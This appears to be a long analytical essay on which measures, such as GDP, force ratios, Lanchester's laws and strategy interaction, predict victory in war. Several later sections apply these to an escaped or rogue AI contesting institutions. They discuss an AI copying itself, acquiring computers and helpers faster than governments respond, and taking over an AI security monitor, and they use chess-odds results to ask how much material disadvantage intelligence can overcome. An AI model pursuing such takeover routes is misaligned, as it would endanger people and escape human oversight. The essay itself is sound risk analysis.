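Before Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, Western experts tried to judge how well the two armies would fight, which plainly mattered. *The Russia-Ukraine War*, a 2024 report by O'Brien and Eliot Cohen, finds that they grossly overestimated Russia, dismissed Ukraine's chances of resisting effectively and expected a quick, decisive war. For years, some experts had opposed sending Ukraine important weapons because they thought a war would end before the weapons could make much difference.

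When Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, it had more equipment, though its advantage was smaller than its reputation suggested. *Preliminary Lessons in Conventional Warfighting from Russia's Invasion of Ukraine*, by the British defence institute RUSI, reports that Russia had 2,433 artillery guns to Ukraine's 1,176 and 3,547 rocket launchers to Ukraine's 1,680. Russia also misled Ukraine about where the main attack would come, and so outnumbered the defenders north of Kyiv by 12 to 1. Military planners commonly assumed, as Marshall noted in 1966, that an attacker needs a local advantage of three to one. Russia planned to complete the invasion in ten days and annex the country by August, but its troops had withdrawn from around Kyiv within six weeks.

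Russia kept its invasion plan so secret that it surprised its own army as well as Ukraine. Most units received their orders about a day before the invasion and set out without enough fuel, food, ammunition or usable maps. Columns crowded onto the same roads, and many soldiers drove into towns with unloaded weapons because they did not expect a fight. RUSI's researchers think the plan's greatest weakness was that it had no fallback. When the rapid advance failed, Russian forces remained in exposed positions while Ukraine mobilised and two of its artillery brigades shelled them.

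RUSI presents its account as testimony rather than an academic study, and it relies on data from the Ukrainian General Staff, much of it still secret. But CSIS, an American think tank, reached a similar diagnosis in *Russia's Ill-Fated Invasion of Ukraine*, which blames poor planning, serious logistical problems and low combat readiness.

Some of this would have been hard for outsiders to know. A commentary in War on the Rocks mentions that Russian officers falsified reports, and that the war plan departed from Russia's own doctrine, exercises and past operations. An analyst who had studied that doctrine carefully would therefore have predicted a different and probably better attack. The National Interest's *Why Did the Experts Fail to Predict Russia's Invasion of Ukraine?* (2024) replies to O'Brien and Cohen that wars are inherently hard to predict. This is a good defence of the experts'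 errors, but it does little to justify their certainty, which O'Brien also criticises.

Ukrainian intelligence analysts made a different mistake. They correctly judged that the Russian force north of Kyiv was too small to surround and take the city. But they wrongly assumed that Russian planners had made the same calculation, and so concluded that the force must be a diversion from the main attack further east.

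Bad estimates also misled Germany in the Atlantic. Dönitz tracked tonnage sunk, which was an unsuitable measure. Watts reports that he also accepted his captains' inflated claims of tonnage, and twice accepted assurances that nobody had broken Enigma.

### Judging the wrong period

A judgement can also persist after the conditions that made it true have changed. In 1941, John Gunther claimed that Britain was the strongest military power in Asia. According to Bracken, that had been correct for nearly a hundred years. By 1941 the claim rested largely on reputation, though a crude count of population would have supported it. Harrison (1998), in *The economics of World War II*, calculates that in 1938 Britain, France and their empires had nearly 700 million people, while Germany, Italy, Japan and their colonies had 260 million.

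By late 1941 Britain could use little of that strength in Asia. France had surrendered, and British forces were fighting Germany and Italy in Europe, the Atlantic and North Africa. On 10 December Japanese aircraft sank the battleship *Prince of Wales* and the battlecruiser *Repulse* off Malaya. On 15 February 1942 about 85,000 British, Indian and Australian troops surrendered at Singapore, Britain's main base in the region, to a Japanese force less than half as large. An accurate, up-to-date count of soldiers would also have misled observers, because Japan controlled the air and the sea, and many of its troops had fought in China.

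Gunther's remark is weak evidence for Bracken's broad rule that perceptions of power almost always lag behind real changes. Japan's commanders evidently did not share Gunther's view of Britain, or they would have been less willing to attack.

### When economic output pointed to the winner

Total economic output, or gross domestic product (GDP), was a better guide. The side with the larger combined GDP won the Second World War, and Harrison concludes that economics ultimately determined the outcome. But the size of the Allied advantage in his figures depends heavily on which countries are included and when.

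| Sides compared | Year of the output figures | Allied GDP divided by Axis GDP |
|---|---|---|
| The alliances of 1938, with their empires | 1938 | 1.4 |
| Britain and France against Germany, Italy and Japan, without empires | 1938 | 0.7 |
| All the territory each side held in 1942, with China among the Allies | 1938 | 1.3 |
| The great powers on each side in 1942 | 1938 | 2.4 |
| The great powers on each side in 1942 | 1941 | 2.0 |
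| The great powers on each side in 1942 | 1944 | 3.3 |

The last three ratios are approximate. They depend partly on published Soviet figures, and Harrison reports in *Economics of WW2*, a page of data for the book, that a spreadsheet error affected those figures. The Allied lead grew after 1941 mainly because the GDP of the United States nearly doubled between 1938 and 1944.

The highest ratios also depend on hindsight, because they count the United States and the Soviet Union as Allies. An economist in 1938 could not have known that both would join, and might reasonably have judged Britain and France weaker than the three Axis powers. In 1941, the eventual Allies had twice the output of the Axis but were losing.

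Harrison therefore divides the war into two periods. Until about the end of 1941, Germany and Japan won through surprise, speed and better use of their forces. They needed a quick victory but did not get one, because their enemies were more willing to resist than they had expected and managed to delay defeat. From 1942 it became a war of attrition in which the Allies could make mistakes, replace their losses and keep building. Between 1942 and 1944 they produced five times as many tanks as the Axis and two and a half times as many combat aircraft. Economic output was therefore a poor guide to the fall of France, though a good one to the eventual Allied victory.

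Even in a long war, an economy only helps to the extent that a government can turn it to military use. In simple terms, a country's war effort is

*W* = *s* × *Y*

where *Y* is its total output and *s* is the share it devotes to the war. Before the war the German and Soviet economies were roughly the same size. Harrison points out that if Germany had devoted 60 percent of its output to the war and the Soviet Union only 30 percent, Germany would have won in the east. In fact the Soviet Union moved 44 percent of its national product from civilian to military use in two years, the fastest shift among the great powers. Italy never managed much more than 20 percent, but this hardly mattered, since its economy was so small beside those of Britain and America that even a much greater effort would have changed little.

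Conquered territory was worth less than its prewar output suggested. Germany extracted 30 to 40 percent of the wartime national product of France, the Netherlands and Norway, but far less from the poorer farming regions of Eastern Europe that it had expected would make it self-sufficient. China had a larger population and economy than Japan and its colonies, yet its economy disintegrated when Japan attacked in 1937. Harrison thinks poor countries generally collapsed under massive attack because they had few industries besides agriculture and lacked the administration to keep food and supplies moving. He considers the Soviet Union an exception and attributes its survival to coercion, leadership, national feeling, central planning and a system that forced farmers to feed the towns.

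The historian Richard Overy objects to treating the Allied victory as inevitable. *Victory Under Scrutiny*, the Wilson Quarterly's review of his book, reports that he complains that too many people let the production figures "speak for themselves", although more weapons are not necessarily better ones. War Room, the US Army War College's online journal, draws on his work to make a similar point after noting that the Allies built seven times as many ships as Germany and Japan in 1943. Harrison's account is compatible with much of this. He thinks Germany and Japan could have defeated forces of equal size throughout the war, and that the British and Americans needed about three times the opposing forces to beat them. Output predicted the winner because the war lasted for years, the Allies could convert factories to make weapons and ship those weapons to the front, and their lead was large enough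 to outweigh the enemy's greater skill.

### Why surprising defeats are a biased sample

Historians have written a great deal about France's defeat in 1940 because it was so unexpected. Conquests by tiny forces, such as those of Cortés and Pizarro, are memorable for the same reason. Wars in which a large, rich country defeats a small, poor one get less attention. Suppose the side with the larger economy won 70 out of 100 wars. A writer who studied only the other 30 might conclude that economic size was useless for predicting the winner, even though the larger economy won more than twice as often as it lost.

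Watts replies that his hand-picked cases need only differ from one another to show that no single criterion suits every contest. This defence holds only for that claim. The five cases prove that a lead in tanks or territory can mislead, but they don't show how often it does. Only statistical tests across many wars chosen without regard to who won could show that.

A further bias comes from wars that never took place. Governments that expect to be crushed usually give in or avoid a quarrel, so the wars that do occur tend to be between sides that both saw some chance of success. Harrison remarks that if Germany and Japan had been poor farming nations the size of Liechtenstein, they would never have attacked the great industrial powers. Size may therefore have its greatest effect before any fighting begins, so studying battles would not reveal it.

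Hindsight makes the missing factor look more obvious than it was. After a defeat, a historian can choose among doctrine, planning, morale, supply, intelligence and luck, and will almost always find one in which the loser did badly. The fall of France, for example, has rival explanations. Chance is particularly hard to rule out in that case because the German commanders expected to fail. If they were right about the odds, the attack might have failed most of the time if it were repeated, and the lesson about massed tanks would be weaker than it seems.

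One partial remedy is to ask whether the proposed missing factor also fits cases in which the favourite won. Fighting skill alone does not fit them well. If Harrison is right that Germany kept its advantage in skill until the end of the war, the skill that helped defeat France in 1940 was still there in 1944, when Germany was losing. Skill mattered much more in a short campaign between fairly equal forces than in a long war against opponents with three times Germany's output. This lesson is narrower than "doctrine beats numbers", but it fits both cases.

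### Applying the cases to an AI

All the competitors in these cases were states, with territory, factories and soldiers who needed food. They couldn't copy their best generals the way an AI could copy itself onto another computer. The cases therefore can't show which measures would decide a contest between an AI and institutions, and their numbers don't transfer to one. For example, it would be a mistake to assume that institutions would be safe with three times an AI's resources.

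The historical cases are more useful as a source of questions. The claim that an AI would win because it is more intelligent resembles the claim that France would hold because it had enough tanks. Both leave out how a side would use its advantage and what its opponent would do. So does the claim that institutions would win because they own the factories and armies. In either case, an assessor should ask what must happen before the advantage affects the outcome, and how long that would take.

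An AI's strength is likely to be harder to estimate than Russia's was. Western experts could study decades of Russian exercises and several recent wars, and they still badly overestimated the Russian army in 2022. No AI has fought a war against institutions, so assessors have to use tests and much smaller incidents to infer how well one would fight. They could also underestimate an AI, as Gunther and the leaders he interviewed underestimated Japan.

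The American atomic monopoly is less reassuring than it may seem. The United States did not use it to dominate the world, partly because it had few bombs and partly because its leaders would not accept the deaths. A hostile AI might be willing to cause those deaths. A new capability would also be more dangerous if its holder could reproduce it cheaply, which may be possible with software but wasn't with early atomic bombs.

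The effect of delay is the hardest part of the Second World War to apply to AI. In that war, delay helped the side with the larger economy, because it could turn more factories to weapons. If its strength grew slowly, a rogue AI that began with few resources would seem to be in Germany's position, needing to win quickly before institutions could mobilise. If it could acquire computers, money and human helpers faster than governments could organise a response, delay would favour the AI, and the experience of 1942 to 1945 would be misleading.

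## Which measures predict who wins?

Analysts use mathematical models of combat, and statistics on hundreds of battles and wars, to find out how often a measure misleads. The best-known model comes from Frederick Lanchester, a British engineer who in 1914 tried to work out how much outnumbering the enemy matters when both sides have modern firearms.

### Lanchester's two laws

Suppose a Blue force of *B* soldiers faces a Red force of *R* soldiers, and everyone can see the enemy and aim at a chosen target. Each Blue soldier puts enemies out of action at a rate *β*, and each Red soldier does so at a rate *ρ*. In the model, as Watts presents it, each side's losses depend only on how many enemies are shooting and how effective they are:

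*dB*/*dt* = −*ρR* and *dR*/*dt* = −*βB*

Dividing one equation by the other eliminates time and leaves *βB dB* = *ρR dR*. Integrating both sides gives

*βB*² − *ρR*² = constant.

If *βB*² is larger than *ρR*² at the start, it stays larger throughout the battle, so Red runs out of soldiers first and Blue wins. The two sides are equally strong when *βB*² = *ρR*². This is Lanchester's square law, in which a force's strength grows with the square of its numbers but only in proportion to the effectiveness of each soldier.

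For example, if 1,000 Blue soldiers meet 500 equally good Red soldiers, Blue destroys them and has about 866 soldiers left (√(1,000² − 500²)). The survivors could beat a second force of 500 and then a third, and would be evenly matched with a fourth. So 2,000 Red soldiers who arrive in four separate groups are only as strong as 1,000 who arrive together. Lanchester used the model to argue for concentrating forces.

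He thought that older battles had worked differently. With swords and axes, only the men within reach of an enemy could fight, so the larger army's extra men had to wait their turn. A similar result holds when soldiers know only roughly where the enemy is and fire into the area. As the Dupuy Institute's *The Lanchester Equations and Historical Warfare* (2018) explains, losses then depend on the product of both forces' sizes, because a crowded area offers more targets to hit:

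*dB*/*dt* = −*ρRB* and *dR*/*dt* = −*βBR*

Dividing again gives *β dB* = *ρ dR*, so *βB* − *ρR* stays constant. This is the linear law, in which numbers and effectiveness count equally. Johnson and MacKay (2015) associate the linear law with a series of one-on-one duels and the square law with fights of all against all. Researchers have applied both laws to armies, ants, birds, lions and chimpanzees.

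Now suppose 100 advanced weapons, each nine times as effective as a cheap one, face a swarm of cheap ones. Under the square law, 300 cheap weapons can match them, since 9 × 100² = 300². If a cheap weapon destroys 0.01 enemies a minute and an advanced one destroys 0.09, the swarm destroys three advanced weapons in the first minute and loses nine of its own. Each side has then lost 3 percent, and both keep shrinking at the same rate until nothing is left. The advanced weapons are nine times as deadly but destroy only three enemies for each loss, because three enemies are shooting at each of them.

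If the same weapons fought one-on-one, the linear law would apply. Each advanced weapon would destroy nine cheap ones on average before it was lost, so the swarm would need 900 weapons.

| Effectiveness of each advanced weapon, relative to a cheap one | Cheap weapons that match 100 advanced ones, linear law | Cheap weapons that match 100 advanced ones, square law |
|---|---|---|
| 4 times | 400 | 200 |
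| 9 times | 900 | 300 |
| 25 times | 2,500 | 500 |
| 100 times | 10,000 | 1,000 |

The value of a better weapon therefore depends on how the fight is structured. A weapon nine times as effective is worth up to nine times the price in a series of duels, but only three times the price where everyone can shoot at everyone. A small force with better weapons should try to meet its enemies one at a time or stay hidden from most of them, while a large force with worse weapons should try to use them all at once.

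### RAND's four competitions

*How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare* (2026), a RAND study by Heitzenrater, Frelinger and colleagues, applies this reasoning to AI. It covers the competitions between quantity and quality, hiding and finding, centralised and decentralised command, and cyber offence and defence.

ScienceBlog's *The Next War Will Be Won by Whoever Has the Most Expendable Robots* reports that researchers expect AI to favour large numbers of cheap weapons. Their example is the Me 262, a German jet fighter of the Second World War that was about nine times as lethal as the American P-51D. Under the square law, three times as many P-51Ds could match it. The researchers think nine to one is probably about the largest possible advantage in quality over a sophisticated opponent. They estimate that a crewed Chinese J-20 fighter costs 4.7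 times as much as a robotic aircraft similar to the experimental XQ-58. Robotic aircraft also need no pilot training or life support, and an air force could store them for years like missiles.

These figures favour the cheap aircraft only under the square law. At a price ratio of 4.7, the crewed fighter would have to be about 22 times (4.7²) as effective to justify its cost, well above the supposed ceiling of nine. Under the linear law it would only have to be 4.7 times as effective, so a fighter nine times as effective would be the better purchase. ScienceBlog's illustration has the same ambiguity. It describes 300 advanced jets that kill nine enemies for each jet lost, and reports that 950 simpler drones would beat them every time. But jets that achieved that exchange rate would destroy all 950 drones for a loss of about 106. The drones win if each jet is nine times as lethal as a drone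 and the square law holds, in which case the jets destroy only about two drones for each jet lost.

The researchers expect AI to help the side that hides at least as much as the side that searches. They imagine "fog of war machines", AI systems that coordinate decoys, fake radio traffic and troop movements timed for gaps in satellite coverage. They also note that combining data from many sensors is NP-hard, so nobody knows a method that solves every case quickly. That obstacle is weaker than it sounds, because NP-hardness describes the worst cases and a searcher may need only an approximate answer. Their stronger argument is that even a superintelligent system can't analyse information it doesn't have.

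They also expect armies to keep the present compromise, in which senior leaders set objectives and local units decide how to achieve them, because headquarters and units at the front each lack information that the other has. AI would make both more capable without removing that difference. In cyber conflict, an attacker currently needs only one flaw in millions of lines of code, but AI could help defenders by removing flaws before anyone installs the software. The main danger is that an attacker who took over a defender's AI security monitor could gain access to the whole network.

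Burdette and his colleagues recommend that the US military use AI for "mass, deception, mission command, and cyber resilience". They compare armed forces that could all buy robots, so their case for mass does not show whether a rogue AI or its opponents would have more robots.

### Force ratios in real battles

Military planners have long relied on simpler rules about numbers, such as the three-to-one rule, under which an attacker needs three times as many soldiers as the defender. The rule assumes that defenders can dig in and choose their ground. A defender who can hold off three times as many attackers is nine times as effective per soldier under Lanchester's square law and three times as effective under his linear law. In the 1980s the political scientist John Mearsheimer defended the rule for the narrow sector where an attacker tries to break through, while Joshua Epstein argued that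 the historical record contradicted it.

The largest test that Watts describes is Robert McQuie's 1993 analysis of 571 battles, from a database that begins in 1600. The share of battles that attackers won changed much less with numbers than the rule would suggest:

| Attackers for each defender | Battles the attacker won |
|---|---|
| 4.6 to 15 | 83% |
| 3.5 to 4 | 64% |
| 0.25 to 0.75 | 55% |

Attackers won 55 percent of the time even when the defenders had the larger force. Watts concludes that force ratios very rarely drive the outcome of battles, and the Dupuy Institute likewise found them poor predictors in two sets of historical data. But commanders choose when to attack, and one who attacks a larger force usually has a reason to, such as surprise or better troops. A commander therefore can't use the 55 percent figure to predict the result of attacking a larger force chosen at random.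 In McQuie's data, troop numbers alone are a poor predictor at the force ratios where most commanders are willing to fight, but a very large advantage still helps a good deal.

J. H. Engel found in 1954 that Lanchester's equations fitted the battle of Iwo Jima reasonably well, but most later studies found that they described large battles badly. One reason, the Dupuy Institute notes, is that a large battle consists of many smaller fights, some of which follow the square law and others the linear law.

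McQuie made a more basic criticism in 1987, after studying 80 defeats from the Second World War and the Arab–Israeli wars of 1967 and 1973. Lanchester's model assumes that armies lose because the enemy destroys them. But in half of the failed attacks, the attackers gave up before losing 4 percent of their force, and in half of the failed defences, the defenders gave up before losing 8 percent. Among the defeats for which McQuie could identify a main reason, 64 percent were due to enemy manoeuvre, such as an encirclement, a breakthrough or the capture of important ground, and 12 percent were due to casualties and enemy fire.

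This is good evidence that armies rarely fight until they are destroyed. It is weaker evidence that destruction doesn't matter, because the threat of casualties could decide a battle in which few occur. A surrounded commander, for example, may surrender because fighting on would mean losing everyone.

In air combat, knowing where the enemy was mattered more than almost anything else. American investigators reconstructed 112 engagements from the last part of the Vietnam War in which at least one aircraft was lost. In 81 percent of them, the losing crew either did not know it was under attack until it was hit (67 engagements) or found out too late to defend itself (24). A large US exercise in 1977 varied the number of aircraft from one against one to four against four, and this explained only about 10 to 20 percent of the variation in results.

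### Adding unlike forces together

A count of soldiers leaves out their weapons, so the US Army tried to combine everything into one score. In the 1970s its analysts divided weapons into nine categories and scored each weapon against a standard one. An armoured personnel carrier's score, for example, was

0.3*F* + 0.3*M* + 0.15*S* + 0.25*T*

where *F* stands for firepower, *M* for mobility, *S* for its chance of surviving and *T* for the number of troops it could carry. Panels of experts then gave each category a weight. In one version a standard tank counted for 94 points and a standard rifle for 4, and the points of an illustrative American division came to 122,696.

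Stockfisch (1975), in *Models, Data, and War*, argued that nobody knew enough about war to say how many rifles equal a tank, and that adding weapons into a single score hid how much of it was opinion. The ballistics figures were also uncertain, and there were almost no proper field tests. He advised readers to ask whether any such number was a measurement or the output of a model, and whether anyone had tested the model. Marshall later judged that these scores were useful for following long-term trends but failed to predict the results of military operations.

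Political scientists have a similar index for countries, the Composite Index of National Capability (CINC). It averages a country's share of the world total on six measures: population, urban population, iron and steel production, energy use, military spending and military personnel. The equal weights are arbitrary, though changing them apparently makes little difference to the results.

PoliSciData's *Predicting War Just Got Better by Thinking About Who Has Power* reports that Robert Carroll and Brenton Kenkel tested the ratio of two countries' CINC scores on international disputes and found that it predicted the outcome no better than random guessing. They then used machine learning to build a better predictor, the Dispute Outcome Expectations score, from the same data. The data evidently contained useful information about who would prevail that the simple ratio did not capture. However,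 most of these disputes never became wars and many ended in stalemate, so this result does not show that resources are useless for predicting who wins a long war.

### Gross and net resources

Michael Beckley gives another explanation of why such indexes mislead. In *The Power of Nations* (2018), he argues that CINC and GDP measure gross resources and ignore what a country must spend to produce its goods, feed and care for its people, keep order, and protect itself. A country can use only its net resources, those left after these costs, against a rival. A poor country with a huge population may have an enormous economy but little to spare. The ISSF's *Roundtable 11-11 on Unrivaled*, which discusses a book Beckley published the same year, quotes his claim that China's wealth is drained by the burden of "feeding, policing, protecting, and cleaning up after one-fifth of humanity".

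Nobody publishes national accounts of net resources going back two centuries, so Beckley uses a rough substitute, GDP multiplied by GDP per person. If *Y* is a country's GDP and *N* its population, the measure is

*Y* × (*Y*/*N*) = *Y*²/*N*.

Suppose country A has a GDP of $2 trillion and a billion people, while country B has a GDP of $1 trillion and 50 million people. A has twice the GDP, but only $2,000 per person compared with B's $20,000, so B's score is five times as high. Beckley tested the measure on long rivalries between great powers and on data about disputes and wars since the early nineteenth century, and found that it predicted winners better than GDP or CINC. In his historical cases, China lost to Britain in the Opium Wars and to Japan later in the century, even though it had a larger economy than either at the time.

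The improvement does not prove that Beckley's explanation is right. Countries with high income per person also tend to have better schools, more advanced weapons and more capable governments, and any of these could help them win. Multiplying total output by income per person is also a convenience, since no theory implies that the two should count equally. But the distinction between gross and net resources is sound even if this formula measures it poorly.

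### How armies use what they have

In *Military Power* (2004), Stephen Biddle finds that standard measures of material strength predict the results of wars about as well as a coin flip. He attributes much of the difference in outcomes to force employment, the tactics and doctrine by which an army uses its soldiers and weapons.

Biddle argues that since about 1917, firepower has been so deadly that any force in the open is likely to be destroyed. Successful armies responded with what he calls the modern system. Small units spread out, use cover, and move while others fire to suppress the enemy. Defenders arrange their positions in depth and hold back reserves. Better weapons do terrible damage to an army that has not mastered these methods, but much less to one that has. An army that hides well forces its enemy to fire into an area instead of at visible targets, so Lanchester's square law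 describes the fight less well.

Biddle tested the theory on three cases where its predictions differed from those of the usual explanations. In March 1918 German troops broke through British lines with weapons much like those used during the preceding stalemate. In July 1944 the British attacked near Caen with a great advantage in tanks and aircraft, but stalled against a deep German defence. For the 1991 Gulf War, he used a computer simulation of a tank battle in which American forces had destroyed an Iraqi unit with almost no losses of their own. When the simulated Iraqis dug in properly and posted adequate warning, American losses rose sharply, even though American technology stayed the same.

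Biddle's three cases are a small sample, and his statistical tests were indirect because no large database recorded how armies had employed their forces. In 2012 Ryan Grauer and Michael Horowitz collected such data for a sample of wars and found that use of the modern system was strongly associated with victory. Historians tend to describe the winner's methods as good, which is a problem for both studies. To predict a winner from force employment, an assessor would have to judge it before the fighting started, which the experts who overestimated Russia in 2022 tried and failed to do.

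### When the weaker side wins

Ivan Arreguín-Toft argues in *How the Weak Win Wars* (2001) that the best predictor of who wins a war between very unequal opponents is how the two sides' strategies interact. A direct strategy aims at the enemy's armed forces, as in a conventional attack or defence. An indirect strategy aims at the enemy's will to fight, through guerrilla warfare or "barbarism", his term for deliberate violence against civilians and prisoners. If both sides take the same approach, the stronger should win quickly. If one is direct and the other indirect, the weaker side can avoid the battles it would lose and wait for its opponent to tire.

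The article counted a side as strong if it had at least about five times its opponent's power, based on armed forces and population. Arreguín-Toft expanded the article into a book, also called *How the Weak Win Wars* (2005), which defines a war as a conflict with 1,000 battle deaths a year. The French Ministry of Defence (2013) reproduces the book's results for 1800 to 2003, which can be used to work out the number of wars in each group.

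| Strategies | Strong side won | Weak side won | Wars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same approach | 116 (76.8%) | 35 (23.2%) | 151 |
| Opposite approaches | 8 (36.4%) | 14 (63.6%) | 22 |
| All | 124 (71.7%) | 49 (28.3%) | 173 |

The difference between the groups is large, but the opposite-approach group is small. If four of the weak side's 14 wins in that group had gone the other way, it would have won less than half of those wars. The theory also does not explain most of the weak side's victories, because 35 of the 49 came in wars where both sides used the same approach. Someone who always bet on the stronger side would have been right in 124 of the 173 wars. Switching the bet to the weaker side whenever the approaches differed would have raised that to 130, a slight improvement overall because the approaches differed in only a few wars.

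Opposite approaches may matter partly because they prolong a war. The Royal Swedish Academy of War Sciences reports that these conflicts lasted significantly longer, so the stronger side's losses have more time to mount. A great power fighting far from home can usually survive defeat, so its public may come to prefer withdrawal. Andrew Mack argued in 1975 that the weak often win because they care more about the result, while Jeffrey Record emphasises outside help, such as the foreign weapons that reached North Vietnam. These explanations overlap, since a population that cares a great deal can sustain a guerrilla war and may attract allies. According to War on the Rocks, weaker sides also won more often as the two centuries went on, so an average for the whole period may understate their chances today.

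### What the studies agree on

The studies use different data and disagree about which factor matters most, but they agree that material superiority helps predict the winner mainly when it is very large. In closer contests, a side's strength depends on what its opponent can see, reach and avoid, and on how much of its own resources it can spare. Because totals of chips or soldiers don't show this, anyone assessing an AI would have to estimate how much computing power it could use for the contest after meeting its other needs, and whether institutions could concentrate their advantages against it.

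Every contestant in these data was a human or a human organisation. The armies McQuie studied gave up after losing a few percent of their soldiers, but a swarm of drones would feel no fear and might keep fighting until every drone was destroyed. Lanchester's equations could then describe machines better than they describe people. An AI might also keep operating after losses that would make an army give up, or it might abandon a position at once because it had copies elsewhere. Nobody has the data to say which is more likely.

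The record of weaker sides in war is a particularly poor guide to an AI's chances of takeover. Many of them won by outlasting a foreign power until it went home. North Vietnam defeated the United States this way but could never have governed it. An AI seeking lasting control would have to overcome institutions that had nowhere to withdraw to. Arreguín-Toft also excluded the few wars in which the two sides' forces became dramatically more equal. An escaped AI that began with almost nothing and grew quickly would fall into that group, so his success rates don't cover the case that worries people most.

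## How much material disadvantage can intelligence overcome?

An escaped AI would begin without an army, territory or tax revenue, so its chances would depend on how far intelligence can make up for lacking them. People who think intelligence could overcome almost any material disadvantage often start by comparing humans with other apes. Their argument has five steps.

1. Humans control the future of chimpanzees, although chimpanzees are physically stronger.
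2. Humans have this control because they are more intelligent.
3. AI could one day exceed humans in intelligence by as much as humans exceed chimpanzees.
4. That lead would give AI the same kind of control over humans.
5. It would do so even if the AI started with far fewer resources than its human opponents.

Few people would dispute that wild chimpanzees survive only where humans leave them enough forest. The claim that AI could surpass humans in intelligence as far as humans surpass chimpanzees is a forecast, but even some sceptics about takeover accept it for the sake of argument. The main dispute is over why humans gained power over chimpanzees, and whether the same advantage would work against humans, who start with nearly all the resources.

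### Why humans came out ahead of other apes

Humans have existed for about 300,000 years and spent most of that time in small bands with simple tools. Their brains have changed little since, so Barak and Edelman, in *AI will change the world, but won't take it over*, attribute much of the human lead over other animals to culture. Humans are far better than chimpanzees at passing on what they learn, and this may matter more than the differences between individual humans and chimpanzees. Newton achieved more than Archimedes because he had more earlier work to build on, not because he was cleverer. Undergraduates now learn quantum mechanics, although their brains are no better than those of the ancient Greeks.

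Culture can't fully explain humans' advantage over other animals, because a chimpanzee can't learn from books. Humans first needed enough intelligence for language. Barak and Edelman compare this to a threshold in computing. Once a machine can perform a certain small set of operations, it can in principle run any program, limited only by memory and time. If minds work the same way, humans have already crossed the threshold that mattered, and a more intelligent mind would be faster but not different in kind. Nobody has found a way to test this conjecture.

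The cultural explanation is also less reassuring than it sounds, because an AI learns from human culture too. Barak and Edelman estimate that an employee reads or hears about 2 million tokens (words or parts of words) a year, while a future AI might train on a trillion. That is about 500,000 years of one worker's reading and listening, though their essay gives 5 million, apparently an arithmetic error. An AI would start with most of the accumulated knowledge that may have put humans ahead, and its copies could share whatever any of them learned.

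The comparison with apes fails because institutions are a different kind of opponent. Chimpanzees did not build humans, supply their food or have other humans working for them, whereas institutions would have AI systems of their own. Humans also gained their power over chimpanzees without defeating an opponent that had noticed the danger and held most of the resources. Several writers have turned to chess for evidence about contests against such an opponent.

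### Chess with missing pieces

A strong chess player can give a weaker one "odds" by starting without a piece. By convention, a queen is worth nine points, a rook five, a bishop or knight three, and a pawn one. *When do "brains beat brawn" in Chess?*, by the blogger titotal, uses odds to test a remark by Robert Miles, who makes videos about AI safety. Miles had compared humanity fighting an advanced AI to an amateur playing a grandmaster, and thought the details hardly mattered because "you just cannot expect to win against a superior opponent".

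Chess ratings give a way to express how superior the opponent is. A player rated *R*₁ should on average score

*E* = 1 / (1 + 10^((*R*₂ − *R*₁)/400))

against a player rated *R*₂, with a win counting as one point and a draw as half. titotal, who estimated his own rating at about 1100, played the engine Stockfish 14, rated about 3549. The formula gives him roughly one chance in 1.3 million in a normal game. With Stockfish missing its queen, he won nine games out of ten. He won two of the four games he describes in which it lacked both bishops. When it lacked only a rook he lost about 20 games in a row before managing a draw, and played about 30 more before he won.

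At queen odds, he tried to avoid blunders and exchange pieces whenever he could. He began with 39 points of material against Stockfish's 30, a lead of 30 percent. After both sides had exchanged their bishops and knights, he would have 27 against 18, a lead of 50 percent, and Stockfish would have fewer pieces left to set traps with. An extra rook helped much less because it starts in a corner and usually comes into play late, and by then Stockfish had won back most of the difference.

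LessWrong readers of *When do brains beat brawn in chess* objected that Stockfish was the wrong engine for this test. It chooses moves on the assumption that its opponent will find the best reply. When it is far behind, every move loses against perfect play, so it has little basis for preferring moves that would confuse an amateur. A human grandmaster giving odds would keep the position complicated and wait for mistakes.

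The developers of Leela Chess Zero, an open-source engine, have since built versions that do something similar. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025) describes a match at long time limits, with prize money, in which Leela gave a rook to 17 players with an average rating of 2166. Leela won 18 games, drew 8 and lost 5, a score of 71 percent. Turning the rating formula round, a score of *s* corresponds to a rating advantage of

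400 × log₁₀(*s*/(1 − *s*)) = 155 points,

so Leela played like someone rated 2321, which is about the level of a master, without one of its rooks. Every human who won a game played with at least 97 percent accuracy, as judged by Stockfish, and some players lost with more than 90 percent.

In early 2026 the Leela Chess Zero project offered $300 to the first strong titled player to beat its chess engine, Leela, over 30 consecutive blitz games, which last a few minutes each. Leela started each game without its queen, and the human started without one knight. According to *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026), Leela scored over 86 percent in the first 300 games, so the organisers gave players an extra second per move. Only Jeffery Xiong, one of the world's best blitz players, then came out ahead.

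| Engine | Handicap | Human opponents | Engine's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stockfish 14 | Queen | One amateur, rated about 1100 | 10% |
| Stockfish 14 | Two bishops | The same amateur | 50% (four games) |
| Stockfish 14 | Rook | The same amateur | About 98% |
| Leela | Rook | 17 players, average rating 2166, long games | 71% |
| Leela | Rook | Grandmasters in the world's top 50, average rating 2714, mostly blitz | 75% |
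| Leela | Queen for a knight | Mostly international masters, blitz | Over 86% |
| Leela | Queen for a knight | Jeffery Xiong, blitz with an extra second per move | 41% |

titotal's general point survives, since some handicap would always be too large. Nobody expects Leela to win with only a king. But his estimate of where the limit lies was far too favourable to humans, because it came from an engine that nobody had designed for the task. Anyone who had used the Stockfish results to judge how large a handicap was safe would have been badly wrong about Leela.

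Leela's improvement at odds chess required a better model of fallible opponents as well as more calculation. *Search-contempt* (2025) reports that earlier odds versions improved as they examined more positions per move, but only up to about 800 positions at queen odds and 10,000 at rook odds. Beyond that, they began to play like ordinary engines and got worse. A new search method added about 150 rating points against humans online. An AI that assumed governments would always respond correctly might likewise reject plans that would work against real ones.

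Leela has also had a lot of practice. By December 2025, its odds versions had played more than a million games, and losing a game did them no harm. Barak and Edelman point out that a chess program can return to an earlier position and try another move, which nobody can do in the real world. An AI could practise parts of a takeover, such as breaking into computers, but it couldn't rehearse an entire takeover against real governments.

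Thinking time matters almost as much as material. When Leela starts without one of its rooks, its results correspond to a rating of 2909 in blitz and 2321 in long games. Humans with the same extra rook are therefore much harder to beat when they have more time to think.

A handicap is also worth more to players who know how to use it. The grandmaster Larry Kaufman, who helps run Leela's odds project, estimates that an extra knight is worth about 1,000 rating points to an international master but perhaps 50 to an average eight-year-old, who will soon lose a piece anyway. When titotal was a child, his father used to beat him while playing without a queen. Institutions have a far larger advantage than an extra queen, but how much it protects them depends on how well they would use it.

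### What chess leaves out

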